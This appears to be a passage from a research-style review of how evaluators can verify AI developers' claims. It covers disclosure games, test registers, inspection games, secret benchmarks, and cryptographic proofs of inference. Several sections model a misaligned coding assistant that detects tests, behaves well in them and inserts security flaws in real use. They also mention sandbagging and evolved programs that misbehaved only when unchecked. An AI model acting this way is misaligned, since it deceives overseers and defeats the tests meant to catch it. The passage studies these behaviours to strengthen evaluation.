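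Later events sometimes reveal that evidence was withheld. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considered investors who learn of bad news from another source. If the managers then release information showing that the news is less bad than feared, investors can infer that the managers had it all along. Suppose half of all developers have evidence, and one with a quality of 0.35 has kept quiet because buyers estimate a silent developer's quality at 0.41. An incident then convinces buyers that this developer's quality is below 0.5. The same calculation on the shorter range lowers their estimate to 0.21 if it stays silent, so the developer now publishes. If the test report is six months old, its date shows that the developer withheld it.

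### Registering tests in advance

The threshold falls as *p* rises, so an evaluator gains from anything that makes the existence of a result public. A developer could register every test with a third party before running it, naming the model version, the questions, the scoring method and a date for the result. If the date passed without a result, the evaluator would know that the developer was holding one back, and unravelling could begin. The evaluator could mechanically count every registered test with no published result as a failure.

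If the developer in the case of the ten variants had to register every test and published only one pass, the evaluator would see ten tests in the register and count the nine unpublished ones as failures. The same rule could cover variants that a company enters privately on a public leaderboard.

A developer could get around the register by testing, say, ten variants in private and then registering a test of one that passed. As with a rerun, this does little harm if the private pass was luck, but the registration is worthless if the variant happens to suit those particular questions. The third party could reduce this risk by choosing the questions from a large pool after the developer registers the model.

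Excuses would also have to carry a penalty. If one registered test in ten really crashed, and nobody could check which, the developer could claim a crash after any bad result. That would put *p* at 0.9 and the threshold back at 0.24. Counting an unexplained crash as a failure would prevent this, but it would also penalise a developer whose computers are merely unreliable. Letting the developer rerun the test under observation would be fairer.

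Finally, a developer could register nothing. Buyers should be suspicious of this if testing is cheap and almost every developer does it. But a small company might not be able to afford an expensive test, so its empty register would be only weak evidence that it has something to hide.

### Whether people distrust silence

A register only helps if people draw the right conclusion from a missing result. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people do, using a laboratory game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information and receivers had to act on what they saw. Participants were paid in cash, and the amount depended on their own decisions, other people's decisions and chance.

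Senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about information that was withheld, at least when they played without repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders who expected more trust withheld more. A developer's marketing staff can presumably also predict what customers will overlook.

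To see how much this credulity could matter, suppose everyone knows a result exists, so the threshold would normally be zero. A share *n* of buyers treat silence as uninformative and estimate quality at 0.5, while the rest reason correctly. A developer that wants to maximise the average estimate then withholds every result below *n*/(1 + *n*). This threshold is 0.17 if a fifth of buyers are credulous and 0.33 if half are. Registering more tests would not lower it.

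Professional evaluators may well be more suspicious than participants in a laboratory experiment. But the participants could have learned from feedback within an hour, whereas an evaluator may never find out what a developer left unpublished. A register could print "result withheld" beside the developer's name so that readers have less to infer for themselves.

### Evidence that attackers can read

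So far, we have assumed that only people the developer wants to persuade read the evidence. But attackers can also read published evidence, and Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* that checkable public evidence can then hurt the people it is meant to help.

In their example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An AI system knows which, wants to help the defender, and can prove the defender's strength publicly but cannot communicate privately. An attacker reads whatever the AI publishes and then chooses what to do. The table gives both sides' payoffs.

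| Attacker's choice | Strong defender gets | Its attacker gets | Weak defender gets | Its attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 | −2 | −10 | 3 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker cannot tell the two types apart. It expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from staying away, so it chooses the minor attack and the defender gets 2 either way.

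The AI discloses a strong defender's strength, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3 instead of 2. If the AI discloses nothing, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The weak defender gets −10, and the AI can't prevent this, since disclosing the weakness would bring the same attack. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5.

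This is another case of unravelling, but here the reader uses the information to do harm. Nobody in the example lies or makes a mistake. The AI would do better to commit, before learning the defender's type, to never publishing anything. Without a binding commitment, it would publish as soon as it learned that the defender was strong.

The proposition is only that such games exist, not that they are common. If the attacker's payoffs stay the same, publication hurts the defender on average whenever a major attack leaves a weak defender with a payoff below 1, so the result does not require a payoff as low as −10. The same incentives would apply to a defender that published its own evidence. If AI companies with good security published independent proof of it, thieves looking for model weights could see which companies had not.

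This seems a good reason to show some evidence only to evaluators. But confidentiality is not always enough. In another of Mattsson and colleagues' games, the attacker knows that the AI will inform the defender privately and changes its plan, which lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2. Publishing selectively can also work. In a third game, some facts are useful only to the defender and others only to the attacker. Publishing only the facts useful to the defender raises the defender's average payoff from 0.5 to 0.75, while publishing everything leaves it at 0.5.

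### How often to inspect

A register of tests is reliable only if the developer enters every test, so somebody has to search the developer's computing records for missing ones. Constant searches would be expensive. Game theorists have studied limited inspections since the arms control debates of the 1960s, as Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) recount in *Inspection Games*.

Suppose that each month the developer either registers everything or cheats by hiding a failed test, which gains it 100. If the evaluator inspects, it always catches the cheating, and the developer loses the 100 and pays a fine of 400. An inspection costs the evaluator 5, and a catch is worth 50 to it.

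If the evaluator always inspected, the developer would never cheat, and the evaluator would have no reason to inspect. If it then stopped inspecting, the developer would always cheat, and inspections would become worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for the evaluator to inspect at random and the developer to cheat at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

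- The developer is indifferent if the evaluator inspects at a rate *r* where 100(1 − *r*) − 400*r* = 0, which gives *r* = 20%.
- The evaluator is indifferent if the developer cheats at a rate *c* where 50*c* − 5 = 0, which gives *c* = 10%.

The developer's rate of cheating depends only on the evaluator's payoffs, so it stays at 10% when the fine rises to 900. The higher fine halves the rate of inspection to 10%, because the evaluator can keep the developer indifferent between cheating and complying with fewer inspections. As a result, the developer cheats undetected in 9% of months instead of 8%.

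Here the evaluator responds to a bigger fine by inspecting less, so the fine doesn't deter cheating as it would if the chance of detection were fixed. Cheaper inspections would reduce cheating. If each cost 2.5, the developer would cheat only 5% of the time. Doubling the evaluator's reward for catching the developer cheating would have the same effect.

The evaluator can end cheating by committing to inspect slightly more than 20% of the time. At 21%, a developer's expected payoff from cheating is 0.79 × 100 − 0.21 × 400 = −5, so it complies. The evaluator spends an average of 1.05 a month on inspections and never catches anyone. If a catch is worth 50 because it prevents 50 of harm, the evaluator would lose an average of 5 a month without this commitment.

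Such a commitment is hard to keep. Once the developer complies, every inspection costs 5 and finds nothing, so an evaluator with a tight budget will want to skip a few. If the developer expects that, it will start cheating again. The evaluator therefore needs something to hold it to the announced rate, such as a legal duty, a budget reserved for inspections, or a public lottery that picks the months.

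The result also rests on assumptions that may not hold for AI:

- **Inspections always find cheating.** If they found it only half the time, the evaluator would have to inspect more than 40% of the time. If they found it less than 20% of the time, even constant inspection would not deter the developer.
- **The evaluator knows what cheating is worth.** If the developer stood to gain 150 and not 100, the necessary rate would be just over 27%, and a developer facing 21% would cheat every month. An evaluator who is unsure needs a wide margin.
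- **The developer believes the announced rate but cannot predict the date.** With a week's warning it might be able to clean up its records.
- **The developer can pay the fine and cares only about its average return.** A company close to bankruptcy might gamble.
- **The evaluator never accuses an honest developer.** Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, allow for false alarms and still find that announcing the procedure leads to legal behaviour under reasonable assumptions.

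The evaluator must also not run out of inspections. In a talk for the research institute MS2Discovery, Bernhard von Stengel described a game with a limited number of inspections, in which commitment induces legal behaviour only while some remain. An evaluator with a fixed number of visits a year should probably not let the developer know when it has used the last one.

Leshem and Tabbach show in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* that when enforcement can repair the harm from a violation, an authority may prefer to wait and match its effort to the violations that occur, rather than commit to a level of enforcement in advance. An evaluator that hears of a leak or an incident would want to inspect at once, whatever inspection rate it had announced. It can keep that freedom by committing to a minimum rate and holding some visits in reserve.

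## Game models of AI testing

In the inspection games above, an inspection always detects cheating. Testing an AI system is less reliable, even when the developer reports every result. The developer may have trained the system for the tasks on the test and neglected everything else, or the system may behave differently once people use it. Game theorists have modelled the first problem with the developer as the strategic player, and the second with the system in that role.

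### A developer that trains for the test

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, describe a game between an evaluator and a developer. A *task* is anything that gives a model a score, from a single question to a whole benchmark. Its relevance is how often it comes up in real use. The game has three steps:

1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and how it will turn the results into a published score. The choice may involve chance.
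2. The developer, knowing these rules, decides what model to build.
3. The evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

The developer wants the highest published score. The evaluator wants the best average performance over all tasks, weighted by relevance, but it cannot measure this because it does not know every task that matters. The developer may know some tasks that the evaluator doesn't, since developers often have private tests. Other tasks may be unknown to both.

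In this game, a developer who puts more effort into tested tasks has less left for untested ones. This problem arises even though nobody cheats, the score is accurate, and the developer need not have seen any test questions.

Suppose there are 25 equally relevant tasks, and the developer has 100 days for training. Spending *d* days on a task gives a score of 10√*d* out of 100. The evaluator knows only four of the tasks and publishes them as its test. The developer spends 25 days on each of the four, so its model scores 50 on the leaderboard but averages only 8 over all 25 tasks. Spending four days on every task would have given users a much better model, with a score of 20 on each task, but the leaderboard score would have fallen from 50 to 20.

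Truong and colleagues prove a general version of this. Once the evaluator fixes and publishes a test, the developer's best choice depends only on the tasks in it. Whatever the scoring rule, the test could omit a task that makes this choice wrong for users. To prove it, they pick a model that the developer would reject and add an untested task at which that model is far better. The theorem shows only that any published test can fail. A fixed test might still work well if training for its tasks also improved the model at the others.

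Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list secret and announces that it will draw one task from it at random. The developer knows about all 25 tasks but considers each equally likely to be on the list, so it does best to spend four days on each. Users get the model that scores 20 on everything, even though the evaluator still knows only four tasks.

Keeping the list of tasks secret matters more here than drawing from it at random. If the developer learned which four tasks were on the list, it would go back to spending 25 days on each, because a random draw from those four rewards the same training as a test of all four. The evaluator gains because the developer thinks the evaluator may know more than it does. The developer still does no training for tasks it has never thought of.

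A second theorem limits how much users can lose when the evaluator draws a single task in this way. The shortfall from the best possible average is at most

4*B* × distance between the developer's beliefs and real-world relevance

Here *B* is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. The distance is the share of probability that must move to make the developer's beliefs about the test match the true relevance of each task. If they already match, the distance is zero and users lose nothing.

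This bound is loose. Suppose the developer thinks that only 16 of the 25 tasks could be on the evaluator's list. It spends 6.25 days on each of those and scores 25 on each, so its average over all 25 tasks is 16, only 4 points below the best possible. The distance is 9/25, or 0.36, and *B* is 100, so the theorem guarantees only that the shortfall is at most 144 points, which is more than the whole 100-point scale.

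In general, the shortfall cannot exceed *B*, so the guarantee is informative only when the distance is below a quarter. An outsider also cannot directly measure what a developer believes about a secret test. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why secrecy can help than for judging a particular benchmark.

### How a secret test wears out

If a model's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, a published score based on one random task has the same standard deviation, which makes it too noisy to separate two models 5 points apart. Averaging 25 tasks from a pool of 100 would reduce the standard deviation to about 3.5 points. But Truong and colleagues assume that the developer sees each task after the evaluator has used it, so the developer learns more about what the evaluator tends to test when the sample is larger.

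They model a developer that knows every task, starts with correct beliefs about relevance and revises them as it watches the draws. After it has seen *m* of them, the shortfall is at most

4*Bm* / (*m* + |*F*|)

where |*F*| is the total number of tasks. The table applies this to 1,000 tasks, with ten revealed each round and *B* = 1.

| Round | Tasks revealed so far | Largest possible shortfall under the bound |
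|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.67 |
| 33 | 330 | 0.99 |
| 34 | 340 | 1.01 |

Since the shortfall cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative from the 34th round on. Revealing five tasks a round would delay this to the 67th round.

The test can remain useful after round 34, when the original bound becomes uninformative. On any task, the scores of the best model and the developer's model differ by at most *B*. Using this fact directly in the proof halves the bound, which would then remain informative until round 100. However, the proof also gives the developer's initial beliefs the weight of 1,000 observations, one for each task. If they had the weight of only 100, the original bound would become uninformative in the fourth round. An evaluator could not easily tell whether 1,000 or 100 was closer to the truth, so it should not use the formula to set an expiry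 date for the test.

### Adding the missing tasks

Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind is not enough, because the developer also learns which kinds of task the evaluator favours. Truong and colleagues propose continually adding tasks from areas that the test has neglected. An evaluator could find these areas through incident reports, audits of its own coverage and user complaints. In their model, worse failures attract more complaints, which helps the evaluator find the largest gaps. But complaints reveal only the failures that users notice, and a programming assistant that leaves subtle security holes might attract none.

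New tasks also make the developer's knowledge outdated. If each round the evaluator replaces a tenth of its test and reveals ten tasks, the developer never has more than about 100 useful observations. The part of the shortfall caused by leaked information then never exceeds 0.36, its limit in the tenth round.

Truong and colleagues studied these effects on more realistic tasks, using the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They fitted a statistical model that explains the answers through eight underlying skills, then simulated a developer dividing a fixed capacity among those skills. The simulated evaluator knew only 90 of 400 tasks, and those 90 needed none of four hidden skills.

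When the evaluator published its tasks, performance across all 400 stayed well below the best possible, no matter how many of the 90 it published. With a secret random draw, performance approached the best possible if the developer knew about most of the skills and had enough sample tasks. Over 200 rounds without new areas, the shortfall grew, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. When the evaluator corrected 10% or 20% of its test each round, the shortfall rose at first and then fell.

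The losses from leaked information were small in these simulations, far below the theoretical bound. One chart of the shortfall ends at 0.006, whereas the charts of overall performance run from 0.25 to 0.55. Another chart, covering a wider range of settings, shows total losses of 7.8 over 200 rounds, or about 0.04 a round.

Truong and colleagues also derive a formula for the best number of tasks to reveal, which balances noise against leakage. At two rates of correction, the formula gave about 10 and 12 tasks, while the best numbers in the simulation were 3 and 34. At the faster rate, a wide range of numbers did almost equally well. The study used only a simulated developer, which pursued its score exactly as the theory assumes, so the results show what the assumptions imply but are not evidence that companies behave this way.

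Because tasks share skills, the evaluator in the simulation had to discover only four missing skills rather than hundreds of missing tasks, which is encouraging. But real evaluators add new material slowly. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a collection of benchmarks run from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, although researchers produced hundreds every year. They observe that many benchmarks publish all their tasks and rarely change them, which was the worst combination in the simulation. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that new test items cost more as models improve, because writing them requires scarce expert judgement.

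Keeping a test private also has limits that this model leaves out. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that anyone who can specify a task precisely enough for a test can also train a model on it. So even a secret test may closely resemble tasks developers already train on.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, simulates a market with six developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 customer groups. Switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden scoring rewarded. For example, if a private benchmark gives too much weight to reasoning, developers can still discover this from their scores and train accordingly. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses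 and acknowledge that their modelling choices partly determine the gap it produces.

Secrecy also makes the evaluator harder to check. Outsiders cannot tell whether a hidden test is fair or whether its questions have errors, so they have to trust whoever runs it. As a partial solution, *The Benchmark Ceiling* suggests publishing the procedures for writing and scoring the test while keeping the live questions secret.

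### A system that behaves differently in use

A secret draw hides which tasks are on the test, but the AI system may still recognise that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) models this problem by making the system a player in the game.

Game models of AI testing assume only that the system behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, not that it is conscious or has desires. Such behaviour can arise without any planning. In one experiment, researchers bred self-copying computer programs and tried to weed out those that copied themselves quickly. They checked the copying rate only in certain test episodes, and the programs evolved to copy quickly in all the others.

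In the main example, a company tests a programming assistant 1,000 times and releases it for 10,000 real uses only if the tests reveal no security flaws. Each time, the assistant either writes secure code or inserts a flaw. There is a 50% chance that it is *aligned* and never inserts flaws. Otherwise it is *misaligned* and would prefer to insert them in real use.

In the simplest version, a misaligned assistant inserts a flaw 1% of the time, whatever the circumstances. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If an assistant passes them all, the odds that it is misaligned are therefore below 1 in 20,000.

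Most of that confidence comes from the assumed 1% flaw rate. An assistant that inserted flaws 0.1% of the time would pass the same tests with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A clean record would then raise the probability that the assistant is aligned from 50% to only 73%.

An evaluator who doesn't know the rate can ask which rate would be the most harmful. If the rate is *p*, the expected number of flaws in use is

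(1 − *p*)^1000 × 10,000*p*

An assistant that inserts flaws at a high rate, *p*, will almost certainly fail the tests, and one with a very low rate will do little damage after passing. Expected damage is greatest when *p* is 1/1,001. At that rate, the assistant passes about 37% of the time and then inserts about ten flaws in 10,000 uses. Kovařík and colleagues reach the same figures by assuming that a misaligned assistant chooses its rate but cannot tell tests from real use, and that it gains nothing from writing secure code or from not being released.

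Under these assumptions, more tests would reduce the harm a misaligned assistant does but would not make the company more likely to catch it. With 10,000 tests, the worst rate falls to 1/10,001, so an assistant that passes inserts about one flaw in 10,000 uses instead of ten. Its chance of passing is still about 37%, so a pass is no better evidence about its goals than before.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, describe two benefits of testing AI systems. *Screening* catches misaligned systems during testing, and *disciplining* improves how they behave afterwards. The paper shows that enough tests can screen or discipline a system arbitrarily well if the evaluator commits to a testing procedure and the system cannot tell whether a task is part of a test.

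The system's preferences determine which benefit an evaluator gets. Suppose a flaw in use is worth 1 to a misaligned assistant. Kovařík and colleagues' formula implies that if writing secure code in use is worth just 0.001 to it, it will do best by never inserting a flaw. It will then always pass and cause no harm, so the tests discipline it completely but do not screen it out. If writing secure code is instead worth −0.01 to it, it will pass only about once in 57,000 attempts. The 37% figure applies when secure code is worth exactly 0 to it, and no evaluator could know a system's preferences that precisely. The figure shows that a long clean record can be weak evidence, but it is not an estimate for any real system.

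### When real use is recognisable

All these results assume that a system cannot tell tests from real use. Kovařík and colleagues cite cases in which language models correctly recognised that they were being evaluated. If a misaligned system can always tell the difference, it can behave well in every test, and a clean record does not change the evaluator's estimate of the probability that the system is misaligned. A test can still show that a system is able to do something, but a poor score does not show that it is unable to, because the system may be underperforming deliberately (*sandbagging*).

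When an assistant can recognise only some tests or some real uses, the effect depends on which it recognises. Suppose it can tell that half of the 1,000 tests are tests, but can never tell that a use is real. The recognisable tests provide no evidence, so the evaluator should draw the same conclusions as if it had run only 500. The worst assistant would still pass 37% of the time, and would then insert about 20 flaws in 10,000 uses.

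Now suppose that all the tests are perfectly convincing, but 1% of real uses contain something that could never appear in a test. A misaligned assistant may then comply whenever it might be in a test, and still insert flaws in the 1% of uses that cannot be tests. However many tests were run, it would pass them all and still cause 100 failures in 10,000 real uses.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Likelihood ratio of a clean record | Belief that the assistant is aligned | Flaws in 10,000 uses if it is misaligned |
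|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed flaw rate of 1% | 1 in 23,000 | 23,000 | 99.996% | 100 |
| Chooses its rate but cannot tell tests from use | 37% | 2.7 | 73% | 10 |
| Recognises 1% of uses for certain | 100% | 1 | 50% | 100 |
| Recognises every use | 100% | 1 | 50% | 10,000 |

With the same payoffs and 1,000 convincing tests, a clean record stops being evidence of alignment once the assistant can tell for certain that more than about one use in a thousand is real. With 10,000 tests, the threshold falls to about one use in ten thousand. The tests still have some value, because the assistant in the third row behaves well in the other 9,900 uses. But the evaluator has to know how often the assistant can recognise real use, and cannot learn this from test results.

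Chen and colleagues find that some screening is still possible when a system has partial information about whether it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues use a version of the same model to show that much depends on what that information is. An evaluator needs to check both whether its tests look real and whether real use has features that no test could copy.

Two further assumptions can fail even when tests look identical to real use. The first is that the evaluator recognises every flaw. If a system can cause harm that looks like good work, a clean record covers only the kinds of harm the evaluator would have noticed. The second is that aligned systems never make mistakes. An aligned assistant that made an honest error once in 1,000 tasks would pass only 37% of the time, the same as the misaligned assistant in the second row, so a clean record would be no evidence of whether an assistant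 was aligned.

### What a realistic test costs

An online post by Vojta, part of a series on the limits of overseeing strategic AI systems, argues that evaluators can afford realistic tests mainly for uses where failure matters least. The argument concerns a system that is capable, misaligned and strategic. Vojta claims that testing before release would give little assurance about such a system, but does not claim that such systems are likely.

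An evaluator can write a question about an imaginary dilemma in a minute, but a convincing copy of an AI company's internal network would need years' worth of consistent documents, messages, code and experimental results, and would have to respond sensibly to whatever the system did. The number of possible contradictions grows faster than the number of details. Ten facts form 45 pairs that have to agree, and 100 facts form 4,950. If a situation would be too much work to stage, the system could tell from the detail alone that it was real. The evaluator's inference then has the weakness in the third row of the table, and the uses its tests leave out may be the most dangerous ones.

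The effort a test takes also depends on who runs it. An academic testing whether a model would sabotage research on its successor would have to invent an AI company, whereas a real AI company could use its own data and projects. The academic could easily test whether a model gives bad advice on grant proposals, though, because academics already write them. An evaluator who works inside a developer can therefore run some tests that would take an outsider too much effort.

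Even real material needs changes before it is safe to use in a test. If the academic has already submitted the proposal, the deadline has passed, and there may be a confirmation email that they would have to remove. For a large project, removing all such traces could take as much work as inventing the project.

An evaluator could also try to narrow the gap by giving the system less information in real use. If test videos are always blurred, for example, the company could blur the real ones too. Restricting information only during tests would make matters worse, because the system could then take full access as a sign of real use. Vojta thinks consistent restrictions are worth trying but doubts they would work for the most important tasks, which tend to need the most information.

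Readers of the post raised several points in reply:

- One who works on such tests said that realistic conversations are much easier to create than realistic tests of *agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Tests that involve the internet or a computer screen are harder still. A clean record is therefore probably better evidence about a chatbot than about an agent.
- Another argued that costs will fall. An evaluator in 2032 could stage a situation from 2026 with much better tools, or generate the surroundings as the system explored them and rewind whenever it noticed a contradiction.

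Vojta agreed that evaluators should run tests set in the past, but expected rewinding to take a lot of work in complex situations, because the evaluator would have to rewind constantly and might end up building most of the environment anyway. A test in 2032 would also come too late for a company deciding whether to release a system in 2026.

Vojta conjectures a link between high stakes and expensive tests but does not formally prove it. Kovařík and colleagues also leave the question open. They expect better AI to help evaluators build convincing tests but also to be better at noticing the tests' flaws, and they call for research into which effect is larger.

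### Tests combined with commitments and penalties

Both models treat testing largely on its own, but an evaluator can combine it with other ways of making claims credible. A test too weak to settle a question by itself may still make a claim credible when combined with a modest penalty or a good reputation.

Suppose a developer knows that its system is unsafe and would gain 100 by selling it as safe. If outsiders would catch the lie only one time in twenty, the fine needed to deter it is 1,900, by the formula given earlier. If the system must also take a test that an unsafe system fails 63% of the time, as in the second row of the table, the required fine falls to about 58, which even a small company could probably pay. The fine deters only a developer that knows or suspects that its system is unsafe, since it does not threaten the AI system itself.

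Reputation can make up for a weak test in a similar way. If an evaluator starts out 50% confident in a system from an unknown developer, a clean test record with a likelihood ratio of 2.7 raises that confidence to 73%. If the developer's history already justified 90% confidence, the same result would raise it to 96%. A customer who needed to be 95% sure could rely on the test for the established developer but not for the unknown one.

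Commitment to acting on test results matters most, because a test changes behaviour only if failing it has consequences. Kovařík and colleagues' results depend on a rule that a single detected flaw prevents release. A company that had spent heavily on a system would be tempted to explain the flaw away, and a system or developer that expected this would have less reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues find that without commitment, testing helps only if the system cannot tell or remember whether it is in a test.

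As in the inspection game, the evaluator must also commit to running the test. There, the evaluator only had to give up a saving of 5 per inspection to keep that commitment. Without inspections, buyers would have to rely on the developer's promise to give up a gain of 100, which is much harder to make credible.

Where no practical test would be convincing, an evaluator can recommend limits on what the system may do. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a person who cannot tell whether an AI adviser wants to help or harm them, and examines how to restrict the adviser's information and discretion to keep the possible damage within bounds. A company could, for example, let a programming assistant propose changes but not install them. The evaluator would then need evidence that the restrictions hold, which may be easier to get than evidence about how the system would behave without them.

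## Proofs of which model was tested and what it computed

The games above assume that the evaluator tests the same model customers later use. In practice, an evaluator usually sends questions to the developer's servers and gets back text that could have come from any model. The evaluator could settle this by inspecting the model itself, but developers rarely want to hand it over.

### What each side keeps secret

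*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a *mutual privacy* problem, in which the evaluator and the developer each need something that the other has good reason to keep secret.

The developer wants to protect details of the model's design and training that would help competitors, as well as the model's weights, which can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. It may also want to hide which version it is running, since it could gain by giving testers a cautious version and customers a more useful one. The evaluator needs to know that testers and customers get the same version.

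The evaluator wants to keep its questions secret because a developer that sees them could train on them, and because questions about cyberattacks or weapons may be dangerous in themselves. But the developer wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the obvious way to get it is to read the questions as they arrive.

Current practice protects the developer better than the evaluator. When an evaluator tests a model through the developer's own interface, the developer can record every question. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The risk of leaks is one reason OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on a "semi-private" set of questions from the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, not the fully private set.

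A neutral third party could see both sides' secrets and report only the result, but the evaluator and developer would have to agree on who that should be, and the developer would have to give up some control. Cryptography and special hardware can partly replace the need to trust a third party.

### Fixing the model before the test

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, a change to a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. A developer can use this to make a *commitment* to a model:

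1. Before the test, the developer hashes the weights together with a long random number and publishes the resulting string.
2. The evaluator runs the test.
3. Anyone who later receives the weights and the random number can recompute the string and see whether it matches.

The random number stops outsiders from confirming guesses about which model was hashed. Without it, a competitor could hash every freely available model and find out whether the developer had relabelled one of them.

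Computing an ordinary hash takes minutes even for a very large model and requires trust only in the hash function. Commitments that work with the proofs described below take longer. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), committing to a model took between 124 and 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model tested, with 13 billion parameters. The developer has to do this only once per model.

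A developer could commit to one model and use another to answer the evaluator's questions, and nobody would find out unless the developer had to reveal the weights. An evaluator working inside the company could recompute the hash on the developer's machines, but an outside evaluator needs some other way to link the answers to the commitment.

### Proving an answer without showing the weights

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) uses the standard terms, in which the statement is public and the evidence for it, called the witness, is private. Here the statement is that the model matching a published commitment gives a particular answer to a particular question, and the witness is the model's weights.

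The details vary, but most systems for language models work roughly as follows:

1. The developer commits to the weights.
2. The evaluator sends a question. The developer runs the model and records the intermediate values of the computation, known as the *trace*.
3. The developer's software encodes the trace as polynomials, along with the equations it must satisfy if every step was correct.
4. The developer commits to these polynomials before it knows where the evaluator will check them. A hash of the commitment usually picks the points, so the evaluator need not be online.
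5. The evaluator's software checks the equations at those points, and checks that the weights in them match the original commitment.

Checking a few random points is enough because two different polynomials can have the same value at only a few points. If their degree is at most 1,000, for example, they share at most 1,000 values. When a point is chosen at random from about 2 × 10^37 possibilities, a false polynomial passes with a probability of at most about 5 in 10^35. The developer also mixes in random values so that the numbers it reveals carry no information about the weights.

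The evaluator has to trust the mathematics behind the hash function and the proof system, and the software that implements them. Some systems also need a one-time setup with secret random numbers. The system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) could use an existing setup with contributions from more than 75 parties, which is secure if at least one of them was honest.

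These proofs have become much faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) presents a system that proves what a 32-billion-parameter model computed from 4,096 tokens (word fragments) on one graphics processor. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a far larger model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a method that needs less computation, in which the developer commits to the whole trace and then reveals a small random sample of it.

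| System | Largest language model shown | Reported proving time | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 388 seconds per answer for a model with 7 billion | Yes |
| Sampled trace (2026) | 7 billion | Milliseconds | Not the sampled ones |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

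*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) is based on DeepSeek-V3, which is larger than any model in the table, but the paper benchmarks only some of the model's components.

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs about 6.4 cents at public prices. Proving a test of 500 questions, each with 4,096 tokens, would therefore take one processor about 13 hours and cost $32. That is affordable for an audit but not for every reply to customers. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) likewise recommends full proofs for audits on demand, and sampled proofs or trusted hardware for other uses.

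Each Sable proof also leaks a little information. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so the system currently suits models whose weights are already public.

Proof systems work with whole numbers, while AI companies normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently on different machines. Sable and FlashProve therefore prove the output of a whole-number version of the model. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. If a developer serves the original to its customers, the proof applies to a similar but not identical model.

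By default, FlashProve checks only one token per proof. A developer could cut off the harmful end of a reply, and the rest would still pass as a shorter reply. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the rule for when it ends.

The developer also has to see the questions to produce the proof. Bucknall and colleagues point out that such proposals protect the developer's secrets but not the evaluator's. The evaluator could wait to reveal its questions until the developer has committed to a model, but it would have to write new ones for the next model.

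### Proving a sample, or the training

Sampled proofs take less computing because they leave most of the model's computation unchecked. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a version that keeps the weights hidden and checks the floating-point model that customers use. If at least half of a computation is wrong, 105 random checks all miss the fault with probability at most 2^−105. A developer that made 2^64 attempts would still have less than a 1 in 2^40 chance of getting a false proof accepted.

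However, the same settings let a developer skip just under half of the work every time. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the work takes 2,073 checks instead of 315, which makes the proof use about 6.6 times the resources. Song's tests on a full model have been small so far. Proving one response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, with only 153 checks.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues extended proofs to training with a protocol called ZkAudit. The developer commits to its training data and final weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data and weights, and the developer returns the result with a proof. An audit of 1,020 training images for copyrighted pictures cost $108.

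ZkAudit could support claims about a model that testing its answers could not, but the demonstrations covered only small image classifiers and recommendation systems. Proving one training step on a single image took up to 328 seconds. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as substantially harder to prove than the model's later use. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, and it does not protect against tampering with the training data before the developer commits to it.

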